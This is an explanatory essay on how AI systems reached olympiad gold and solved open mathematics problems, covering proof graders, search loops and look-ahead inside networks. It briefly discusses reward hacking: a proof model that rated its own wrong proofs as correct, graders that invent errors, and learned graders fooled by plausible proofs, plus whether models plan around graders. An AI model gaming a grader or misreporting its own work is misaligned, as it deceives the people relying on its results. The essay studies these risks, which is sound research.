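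Neither model used the internet or mathematical software. Alexander Wei and Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that theirs was a general-purpose reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning with methods meant to work outside mathematics too. Late in the project they gave it enough test-time compute to think for hours, and the size of the improvement surprised them. Hsu also mentioned progress in grading outputs that aren't single answers, but neither explained how the grading worked.

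Google described a method it calls parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering, instead of following one chain of thought. The company also trained the model on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on olympiad problems. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* quotes DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh as saying that a version without those solutions and tips could reach the same score.

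OpenAI did not describe its model's architecture, training data or computing resources. Neither company said in its announcement how many attempts its system ran in parallel or how the system picked the one to submit. These omissions make it hard to compare the models with students or with each other. The mathematician Terence Tao illustrated this after the contest by imagining a team leader who lets six students share their progress on each problem and then submits only the best solution. Students who would struggle to win bronze alone might reliably win gold that way.

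### The problem both models missed

Problem 6 concerned a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares. The task was to place rectangular tiles, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, and to find the smallest number of tiles that can do this. Here are two ways to tile a 4 by 4 grid, with a dot for each uncovered square and a letter for each tile:

```
Six tiles        Five tiles

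.  A  A  A       A  .  B  B
D  .  B  B       A  C  C  .
E  E  .  C       .  C  C  D
F  F  F  .       E  E  .  D
```

The obvious arrangement, which leaves a diagonal uncovered, takes 6 tiles here and 4,048 on the full grid. Moving the gaps off the diagonal makes room for a square tile in the middle and saves one tile. A larger version of the same idea reduces the total on the full grid to 2,112. Contestants then had to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

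*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes a failed attempt by an ordinary Gemini model. The model settled on 4,048 and tried to prove it by claiming that every tile lies either entirely left of the gaps or entirely right of them. This is false, because tile C in the second grid is left of the gap in row 2 and right of the gap in row 3.

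Few students did better. TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports 569 zeros and six complete solutions. OpenAI's model gave no answer, which Wei counted as progress because language models often present wrong answers with confidence.

The other five problems were unusually easy for an olympiad. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, compares them using difficulty ratings from the coach of the US team, who rated the five between 5 and 25 and Problem 6 at 50. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and the hardest one that AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest therefore could not show whether prose models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems. Epoch AI saw the real advance in reliability, because each model produced five proofs without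 a logical gap, with one submission per problem.

### Training a model to grade proofs

Lean can't check proofs written in ordinary prose, so prose proofs need another check for correctness. Many earlier reasoning models learned from problems with a known numerical answer. This doesn't work well for proofs, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and many theorems have no number to check.

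*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in full. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a wrong one got 0. They then trained a language model to review proofs and predict these scores. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

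A grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the errors it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the errors in a review were real, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second one's score. The second grader's average rating of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's predicted scores stayed just as accurate.

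The grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. At first this model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the grader could easily find mistakes. To address this, the researchers had the model review each proof it wrote, and based 76 per cent of the reward on the proof and 24 per cent on the review. The table shows the maximum reward in several cases.

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
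|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, the model always earns a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It earns even more for finding and fixing the mistake, which encourages it to check its work before it finishes.

For hard problems, Shao and colleagues also ran the model inside a search program. The program starts with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. In each round, it picks the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its reviews, and has the model write a revised proof for every pair. It runs for up to 16 rounds, which produces about 8,000 revised proofs, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

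The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The team's own experts graded the solutions, and the paper came out four months after the olympiad, so these results are weaker evidence than results from a live contest with outside graders.

### A loop around an ordinary model

Huang and Yang did no training at all. They wrote a program that takes an existing model through these steps:

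1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it. This gives it a second allowance of thinking, because a single one (32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro) was usually too small.
3. The same model, with different instructions, acts as a grader and lists errors and gaps.
4. The model can go through the list again and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution, which goes back to the grader.

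The program accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times. With any of Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, it solved the same five problems as the two gold-medal systems. When the evaluation project MathArena had each of these models write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best, they scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent respectively.

But MathArena used human graders, whereas the claim of five correct solutions is Huang and Yang's own. In their first experiments, they also told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They later got solutions without these hints, using more computation. The best support for their method comes from a different contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. MathArena ran their published program on it with Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it 94.5 per cent, which would have placed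 third among 434 contestants. The same model without the program scored 57.7 per cent and would have come 92nd.

### Shanghai, 2026

At the next olympiad, in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores, according to an AFP report in The Standard. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had also achieved perfect scores. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network known in English as RedNote, said that it received the problems after the students' exam, that its model worked within a time limit and without human help, and that it sent the solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. The model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

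Other people ran their own tests. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, posted that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math had all scored 42. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful unofficial test of five models. A proof got 7 points if it was complete and 0 if any essential step was missing. A model that hadn't written the proof checked it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks.

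| System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Not stated in AFP's report |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 42 | An AI model, with review by past medallists |
| GLM 5.2 in its maker's coding agent | 20.7 | An AI model, with review by past medallists |
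| GLM 5.2 in AutoFyn's program | 32.0 | An AI model, with review by past medallists |
| Four models tested by Das | 42 each | Not stated in AFP's report |

The lowest officially graded score in the table is the most useful here because NVIDIA published the method, models and solutions behind it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes a system that used no proof checker, tools or internet access and scored one point above the gold threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

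NVIDIA's program resembles DeepSeek's. Three versions of one model write 384 proofs of each problem, following eight sets of instructions that suggest different strategies. Two of the versions then review every proof eight times each, and the program accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 reviews. If none passes, the models revise the best 16, for up to eight rounds. Finally, each finalist gets 48 more reviews, and the program submits the one with the highest average score. The program used about 4,800 hours of processor time on the whole contest, although it had found all six of its submissions within the first 100 minutes.

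The researchers tested the 16-review rule on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other companies' models to decide which were correct. The rule accepted only about 1 per cent of the incorrect proofs, but it rejected 81 per cent of the correct ones. They preferred this balance because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while the program can keep revising a correct proof it has rejected.

Strict grading doesn't catch an error that every grader misses. One of the accepted proofs swapped columns in a way the problem didn't allow, yet it had received full marks in all 24 reviews, including eight from the third version of the model. In Shanghai, too, NVIDIA's graders and the outside jury both overrated the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, so they put the system at about 32 points, two above the official result.

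### What learned graders change

Unlike Lean's kernel, a learned grader may accept an incorrect proof because it looks right, and training on the grader's verdicts then rewards that proof as much as a correct one. Shao and colleagues wanted to make their model "explicitly aware of its reward function", so its instructions include the grading rules and a warning that it will be penalised for cheating. The model therefore has some reason to consider what a reviewer will object to. This is still a very limited kind of planning over outcomes, and the best way to satisfy a careful reviewer is usually to write a correct proof.

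These systems also don't show that training can work without checkable answers. DeepSeek's grader learned from mathematicians' scores, and the model it was built on had already trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and code. NVIDIA's models learned partly from proofs written by a DeepSeek model. In Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*, Google's Thang Luong said that models trained on final answers had "incomplete reasoning", which his team addressed with longer solutions, but he didn't claim that they had stopped using final answers. Reasoning models got good at mathematics largely by training on problems whose answers a program could check, and some of that skill probably carried over to proofs.

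### Did the search disappear or move?

NVIDIA's result alone shows that a system can reach gold without a formal verifier during the contest or a program that builds a tree of proof steps. Huang and Yang's experiments and DeepSeek's support the same conclusion. The famous 2025 results from Google and OpenAI are weaker evidence because the companies disclosed so little about what ran around the model.

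One reading of these results is that hard mathematics doesn't need explicit search. AlphaProof's program chose which branch of a proof to extend, while the newer programs handle only whole proofs and leave every mathematical decision to the model. They contain so little mathematics that Huang and Yang could use the same one with models from three companies. The surrounding program may also matter less as models improve. AutoFyn's loop raised GLM 5.2's score by 11.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2.0, and Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in its maker's ordinary coding agent. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that already scores close to the maximum of 42 has little room to improve. The loop also couldn't make up for a weak model, and none of the less capable models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

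On the other reading, these systems still search, but in a different form. DeepSeek's program works much like a tree search, with a complete proof in place of a proof state, a revision in place of a tactic, and the grader's average score in place of a value network. It keeps the most promising proofs and builds on them. Deep Think also runs several lines of thought at once to produce what looks like one long answer. Even a single chain of thought can include many failed approaches if it lasts for hours.

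NVIDIA's experiments show how much this outer search contributes. On 30 development problems, the program accepted proofs of 13 after the first round and 24 after the third, so revising earlier attempts nearly doubled the number. Doubling one model's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score only from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts from a second version instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised it to 159. Even the first round involved hundreds of attempts and a panel of graders, so these figures don't measure what a model can do in one try.

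The second reading fits the published systems better. All of them generate many candidates or revisions and use a grader to choose among them, which is search in the broad sense Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021. In partial support of the first reading, the search no longer has to follow individual steps of a proof, and developers no longer have to design it around mathematics. OpenAI's 2025 model could fit either reading. To test between the two readings, someone would have to give a model a single attempt at a new olympiad, with no parallel runs and no selection afterwards. A high score would rule out search by an outside program, though the model might still have searched within its own reasoning.

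## Looking inside: do models search without a search program?

A language model that solves a problem in one long chain of thought has no outside program choosing between branches, but it may still compare alternatives itself. Researchers look for this search by reading what the model writes while it reasons, or by studying its activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes.

If a model writes that an approach has failed and starts another, it is searching in the text, since what it writes next depends on what it has already written. But the text can leave out alternatives that the model evaluated, and a model can settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards.

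Researchers often study a network's activations by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict something from them, such as a later move in a chess game. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

### Habits in reasoning text

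Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits of reasoning with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Someone solving this puzzle might use all four habits:

- Backward chaining: 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8.
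- Subgoal setting: first make 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
- Verification: 30 − 25 − 3 is only 2, so that fails.
- Backtracking: give up on subtracting the 3 and try adding it.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen began to improve sharply, and its answers became much longer, with more verification and backtracking. Before this training, Qwen already used verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining more often than Llama.

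To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers gave Llama extra training before the reinforcement learning. The table shows how it then did on Countdown.

| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| Worked examples with all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
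| The same habits, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical documents rich in the habits | About as good as Qwen |
| Mathematical documents with few of the habits | Little improvement |

The placeholder text shows that longer answers alone weren't enough. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as those with correct ones, so Llama seems to have learned a way of searching from them rather than facts about the puzzles. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

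This is good evidence that the habits help a model learn Countdown, but much weaker evidence about proofs. Even the versions of Llama that trained on mathematical documents were tested on the puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other subjects, but think the most useful habits probably depend on the task. Subgoals may matter much more in a long proof, where a prover can prove lemmas separately, than in a puzzle with four numbers.

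The experiment also revealed a problem with using reasoning text to measure checking. Early in training, Qwen commented on its failed attempts, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one solution after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. A count of these comments would have shown less checking, although the model was still searching.

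Two studies could also report different amounts of backtracking in the same text because they define it differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a language model give each step of reasoning exactly one label, and a step counts as backtracking only if it abandons a line of reasoning that has failed. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a language model count verification and backtracking separately, so a passage where the reasoning model finds a mistake and changes course could add to both totals.

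*ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps reasoning text by similar habits and notes that most self-checking in reasoning models concerns whether a step is logically valid. It considers it debatable whether these models are meant to resemble human thinking. A label such as "backtracking" describes the text, and the process that produced the text could be quite unlike a person changing their mind.

### The unit-distance chain of thought

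In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no program around it to search through proof strategies. Its chain of thought should therefore be a good place to look for search without a search program.

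However, OpenAI released only an edited version of the model's chain of thought. *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* is 125 pages long and describes itself as a "rewritten summary". Readers can use it to learn roughly which ideas the model considered, but not how often the model backtracked or what its exact words were.

The best arrangement known was a rescaled square grid, and Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Early in the document, the model tries taking several arrows of length 1 pointing in different directions and making a point from every possible sum of them. Ten arrows give 1,024 points and 5,120 pairs at distance 1. The model works out that for large numbers of points this is far worse than the grid, because each new arrow doubles the number of points. It then considers whether many arrows of length 1 could fit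 into a structure with only a few independent directions, as they do in the grid.

The failed attempt has produced a subgoal, which the model tests on points spaced evenly around a circle, powers of a single complex number and several other constructions. It gives a reason for dropping each one. It also tries to prove the conjecture using known theorems, but finds them too weak.

Later the model finds that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. These equations might have an enormous degree, meaning that they contain very high powers of the unknown. The model first treats the high degree as an obstacle, then suggests that it could be "a source of possible counterexamples". This is close to the idea behind the eventual disproof, which uses number systems of higher and higher degree. But the model doesn't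 pursue it straight away. It writes that the disadvantages of using such numbers may cancel the gain, and moves on to ideas about closed loops of unit-length lines.

In the last pages, the model mostly checks its work, including whether two points could coincide, whether it has counted any pair twice and whether a known theorem rules out the numbers it needs. It also replaces a construction based on the prime 2 with one based on 3, to avoid some technical complications. The first version hadn't failed, so this change wouldn't count as backtracking under the strict definition in *Apriel-Reasoner*. The change may also have been unnecessary, because the mathematicians who checked the proof found a version with 2 slightly simpler to write down.

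Those mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues, published their own version of the proof, with comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of them, Arul Shankar, observed that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He described the model as moving quickly through a vast range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, which it then developed methodically. A tree search can also try many branches briefly and then extend the best, but here the model seems to have done this in prose.

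Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, said that a lot more thinking might lie behind each written step. If so, the text records only part of the search, and the model may have rejected many more ideas than it wrote down.

A chain of thought is also only one sample. *Global CoT analysis* points out that a model can produce many different chains from the same prompt, and proposes grouping similar passages across them to find recurring patterns. The published chain comes from a successful attempt, so it can't show how failed attempts differed or whether the model found the same idea in other successful ones.

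The opening and closing pages discuss only mathematics, with no mention of what would please a reader or a grader. This is very weak evidence that the model never considered such things, because someone rewriting a chain of thought to explain a proof would probably leave out remarks unrelated to the proof.

### Look-ahead in chess, Sokoban and verse

Most strong chess programs combine a network with a tree search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to play without search. Its training data was 10 million games annotated by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that used search to produce the annotations. The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It had learned from the results of a search but didn't run one when it played.

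A network that plays well without a search program could rely on an enormous number of rules of thumb, or it could look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in a different network, the one that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves.

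The network processes each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model processes tokens, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues found that changing the activations for squares that pieces would move to later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found components that carry information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

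The changes to the activations are better evidence of look-ahead than the probe, because they show that the network's first move depends on the information. The probe alone would show only that the information was present.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play. But the amount of look-ahead varied greatly between positions, so the network doesn't seem to run one fixed search procedure on all of them.

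The network can also look ahead and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether its look-ahead has failed or something else has overridden it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors, meaning general preferences picked up in training, override the look-ahead. So researchers who find a planning mechanism inside a network still have to test how much it controls what the network does.

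Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planning algorithm. Using probes, they could read the network's planned routes and the directions in which it planned to push the boxes. When they altered these plans, the network often followed the new ones.

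Anthropic found something similar in a language model the same year. Its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The model had chosen the last word first and then written a line that led to it, although it produces only one token at a time.

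### What the networks look ahead to

These experiments are fairly strong evidence that networks can look ahead without a search program in at least some tasks. Developers therefore can't rule out planning just because they didn't program it. This ability may also help explain why reasoning models have needed less help from external search programs than Yudkowsky expected in 2021.

But the futures these networks represent are narrow. The chess network represents squares and moves, the Sokoban network routes and boxes, and Claude represented a word that would complete a rhyme. None of this requires predicting effects on the world. People might read the verse, but Claude's plan was about how the line would end, and the experiment did not test whether Claude had considered how a reader would react.

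If Yudkowsky is right that the mechanism matters most, a language model that can work backwards from a rhyme might also be able to work backwards from a reader's reaction, because its training text contains a great deal about people. If Ngo is right that training produces the traits it rewards, rewarding good proofs needn't produce plans about people. The chess and Sokoban experiments can't show which view is right, because those networks have no knowledge of people.

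### An experiment on proofs

Researchers could look for the same kind of planning in a model that writes proofs. The 1959 olympiad problem about the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is a suitable example. A model can use the multipliers 3 and 2 to get 1, as BFS-Prover did. Or it can subtract the denominator from the numerator to get 7n + 1, then subtract twice that from the denominator, which also leaves 1.

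Before the model writes its first step, the researchers would use a probe to try to predict which route it will take. They would then suppress the representation of the multipliers 3 and 2. If the model had planned to use them, it should switch to the other route from the first step, while equally large changes to unrelated activations should not cause this switch.

An experiment on proofs would need new theorems, because a model has probably seen solutions to a famous problem from 1959 and could recite one. The probe would also have to predict the method of proof better than a program that sees only the theorem's statement, since the statement often suggests a method. The experiments on chess, Sokoban and verse don't answer this question for proofs, and reading a chain of thought can't either.

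A positive result would show planning within a proof. To test the consequentialism claim, researchers would also have to look for representations of things outside the proof, such as whether a grader will accept it or what someone will do with it, and check whether changing only those representations alters the mathematics. They could test the handaxe argument by disabling whatever the model uses to look ahead in proofs. If the model also became much worse at planning a business or persuading someone, but not at simpler tasks, that would suggest that the abilities share machinery, as Yudkowsky argued. If the model kept those abilities, mathematical look-ahead would seem more separate than he expected.

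## Research mathematics: open problems solved in 2026 and how

In 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Research requires several things that a contest does not. The statement may be false, or provable only with tools that nobody has invented, so a researcher has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and when to give up. A proof can fill hundreds of pages and depend on new definitions. Somebody has to choose the problem, and the work can take weeks or years. OpenAI reports in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its account of attempting ten research-level problems in February, that such problems also tend to need complete arguments in specialised fields, where it is hard to tell without an expert whether a proof is right.

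These demands call for different kinds of planning. Choosing between a proof and a counterexample, or breaking a long argument into lemmas, means exploring a mathematical space, much as a prover does in Lean. Working on one theorem for weeks requires a way to keep pursuing the same goal, which could come from the model, a program around it or a person repeatedly prompting it to continue. Choosing a problem comes closest to planning over real-world outcomes, because a sensible choice depends on what other mathematicians would find useful, what they are already working on and what resources the attempt will require. We need to know who or what did each of these jobs to judge a result as evidence about planning.

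### One model and the unit-distance conjecture

In May, a single OpenAI model with no search program around it disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The best arrangement of n points known before then gave about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where C is a constant. That exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true for the best possible arrangements. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that this amount can be 0.014, according to OpenAI.

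People chose the problem only loosely, as part of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI was testing the model. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the size of the collection or the number of problems the model solved. The company later ran its models on the unit-distance problem again, with varying amounts of test-time compute, to measure how often they succeeded. Such a test can indicate whether a proof came from one lucky run, but it can't measure how well a model does on open problems in general, because OpenAI picked this problem for the test after the model had solved it.

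Looking for a counterexample may have been the model's most useful choice. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The model made this choice itself, whereas AlphaProof's training program assigned proofs and disproofs at random.

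Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told the magazine that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and had "executed like an amazing mathematician". The model applied known tools from algebraic number theory to geometry, where few people had thought to use them. Within a week, human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

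The model did not have to choose a problem, coordinate with colleagues or manage a budget, so this case required no planning beyond the mathematics.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

In September OpenAI used a very different setup on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its official statement has four versions, and proving any of them settles it. In versions A and B the fluid always stays smooth, while in C and D a singularity can form even though any outside force on the fluid is smooth.

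OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the project step by step:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents running a new internal model to work on all the open ones, and on a few other problems.
2. They divided the agents into groups whose members could send one another messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions A and B, and others received C and D.
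3. They also assigned some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.
4. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts.
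6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof of versions C and D. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 more hours writing and checking it in Lean.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. At about 48,000 tokens per message, far more of this output presumably went into their own work than into talking to one another. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars.

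OpenAI's staff started several projects, treated the Euler result as evidence that one was close to success, and moved computing power to it. AlphaProof's search does the same with proof states. Although the agents found the mathematics, people made the largest decisions about where to look for it.

The general strategy also came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years combining an infinite sequence of smooth solutions, or layers, into a new solution with a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The remaining task was to build the layers so that the combined force stayed smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work. A rival team, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and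 Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also relied heavily on it. They had used several companies' models to produce a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force.

The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and a dispute followed over whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts they had entered into its products. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. The company can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly how much of the approach the agents found independently.

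Lean accepts the formal proof, but a Cambridge team found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a stronger result, a singularity with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026).

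### Hundreds of results at once

Most of the year's results probably cost much less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten full or partial solutions to long-standing problems, which an early version of Astra found in the summer. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. The estimate may leave out attempts at problems that Astra failed to solve.

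On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The French mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medal winner, found answers among them to 16 problems he had worked on for years, and wept, according to the Czech newspaper report e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. They had reached different stages of checking:

| Claim | Released | State of checking |
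|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts in 372 families | 6 October | Three withdrawn; Lean proofs for 300 of the other 719 by mid-October |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension | 26 October | Output published for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | 26 October | Output published; an outside group is examining it |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October, with the proof held back | Committee accepted the Lean proof on 10 November; other material released unassessed on 25 November |

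The three withdrawals came from one sign error. The Indian Express reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that two others used a construction from that manuscript. A single mistake can spread this way when a system produces results that build on one another. Lean had checked fewer than half of the manuscripts' main results.

The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the published manuscript as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves that is known to imply Kakeya. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers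 assume, states that there is a limit to how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. The scientists who proposed it are among those examining the disproof.

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires showing that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have shown only the first. A blog post critical of the secrecy, *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), quotes the company as saying that its models had a written proof on 9 September and finished formalising it in Lean on 16 October, more than five weeks later.

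Five physicists then checked whether the Lean theorem was the one OpenAI had announced, which a proof checker can't do. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it depends on, which a proof checker can't detect either.

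Tadeusz Balaban did much of that earlier work in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, this part of the problem had stayed open mainly for lack of skilled labour. A model that can keep a 1,147-page argument coherent can supply that labour without setting a new direction for the field. Witten thinks the second part of the problem has no such earlier work to build on, and guesses that a solution is far off.

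### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number, with a real part and an imaginary part, as its input. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other numbers. According to the hypothesis, all of the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. If the hypothesis is true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

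Claude's first reported attempt failed, but it is the better documented of the two. In the summer Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a task. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs, tested ideas against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

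The subagents proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the relevant zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 per cent. They didn't prove the hypothesis itself, and Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof. Claude then had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the result. According to Anthropic, the whole effort took 31 million tokens of output, about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

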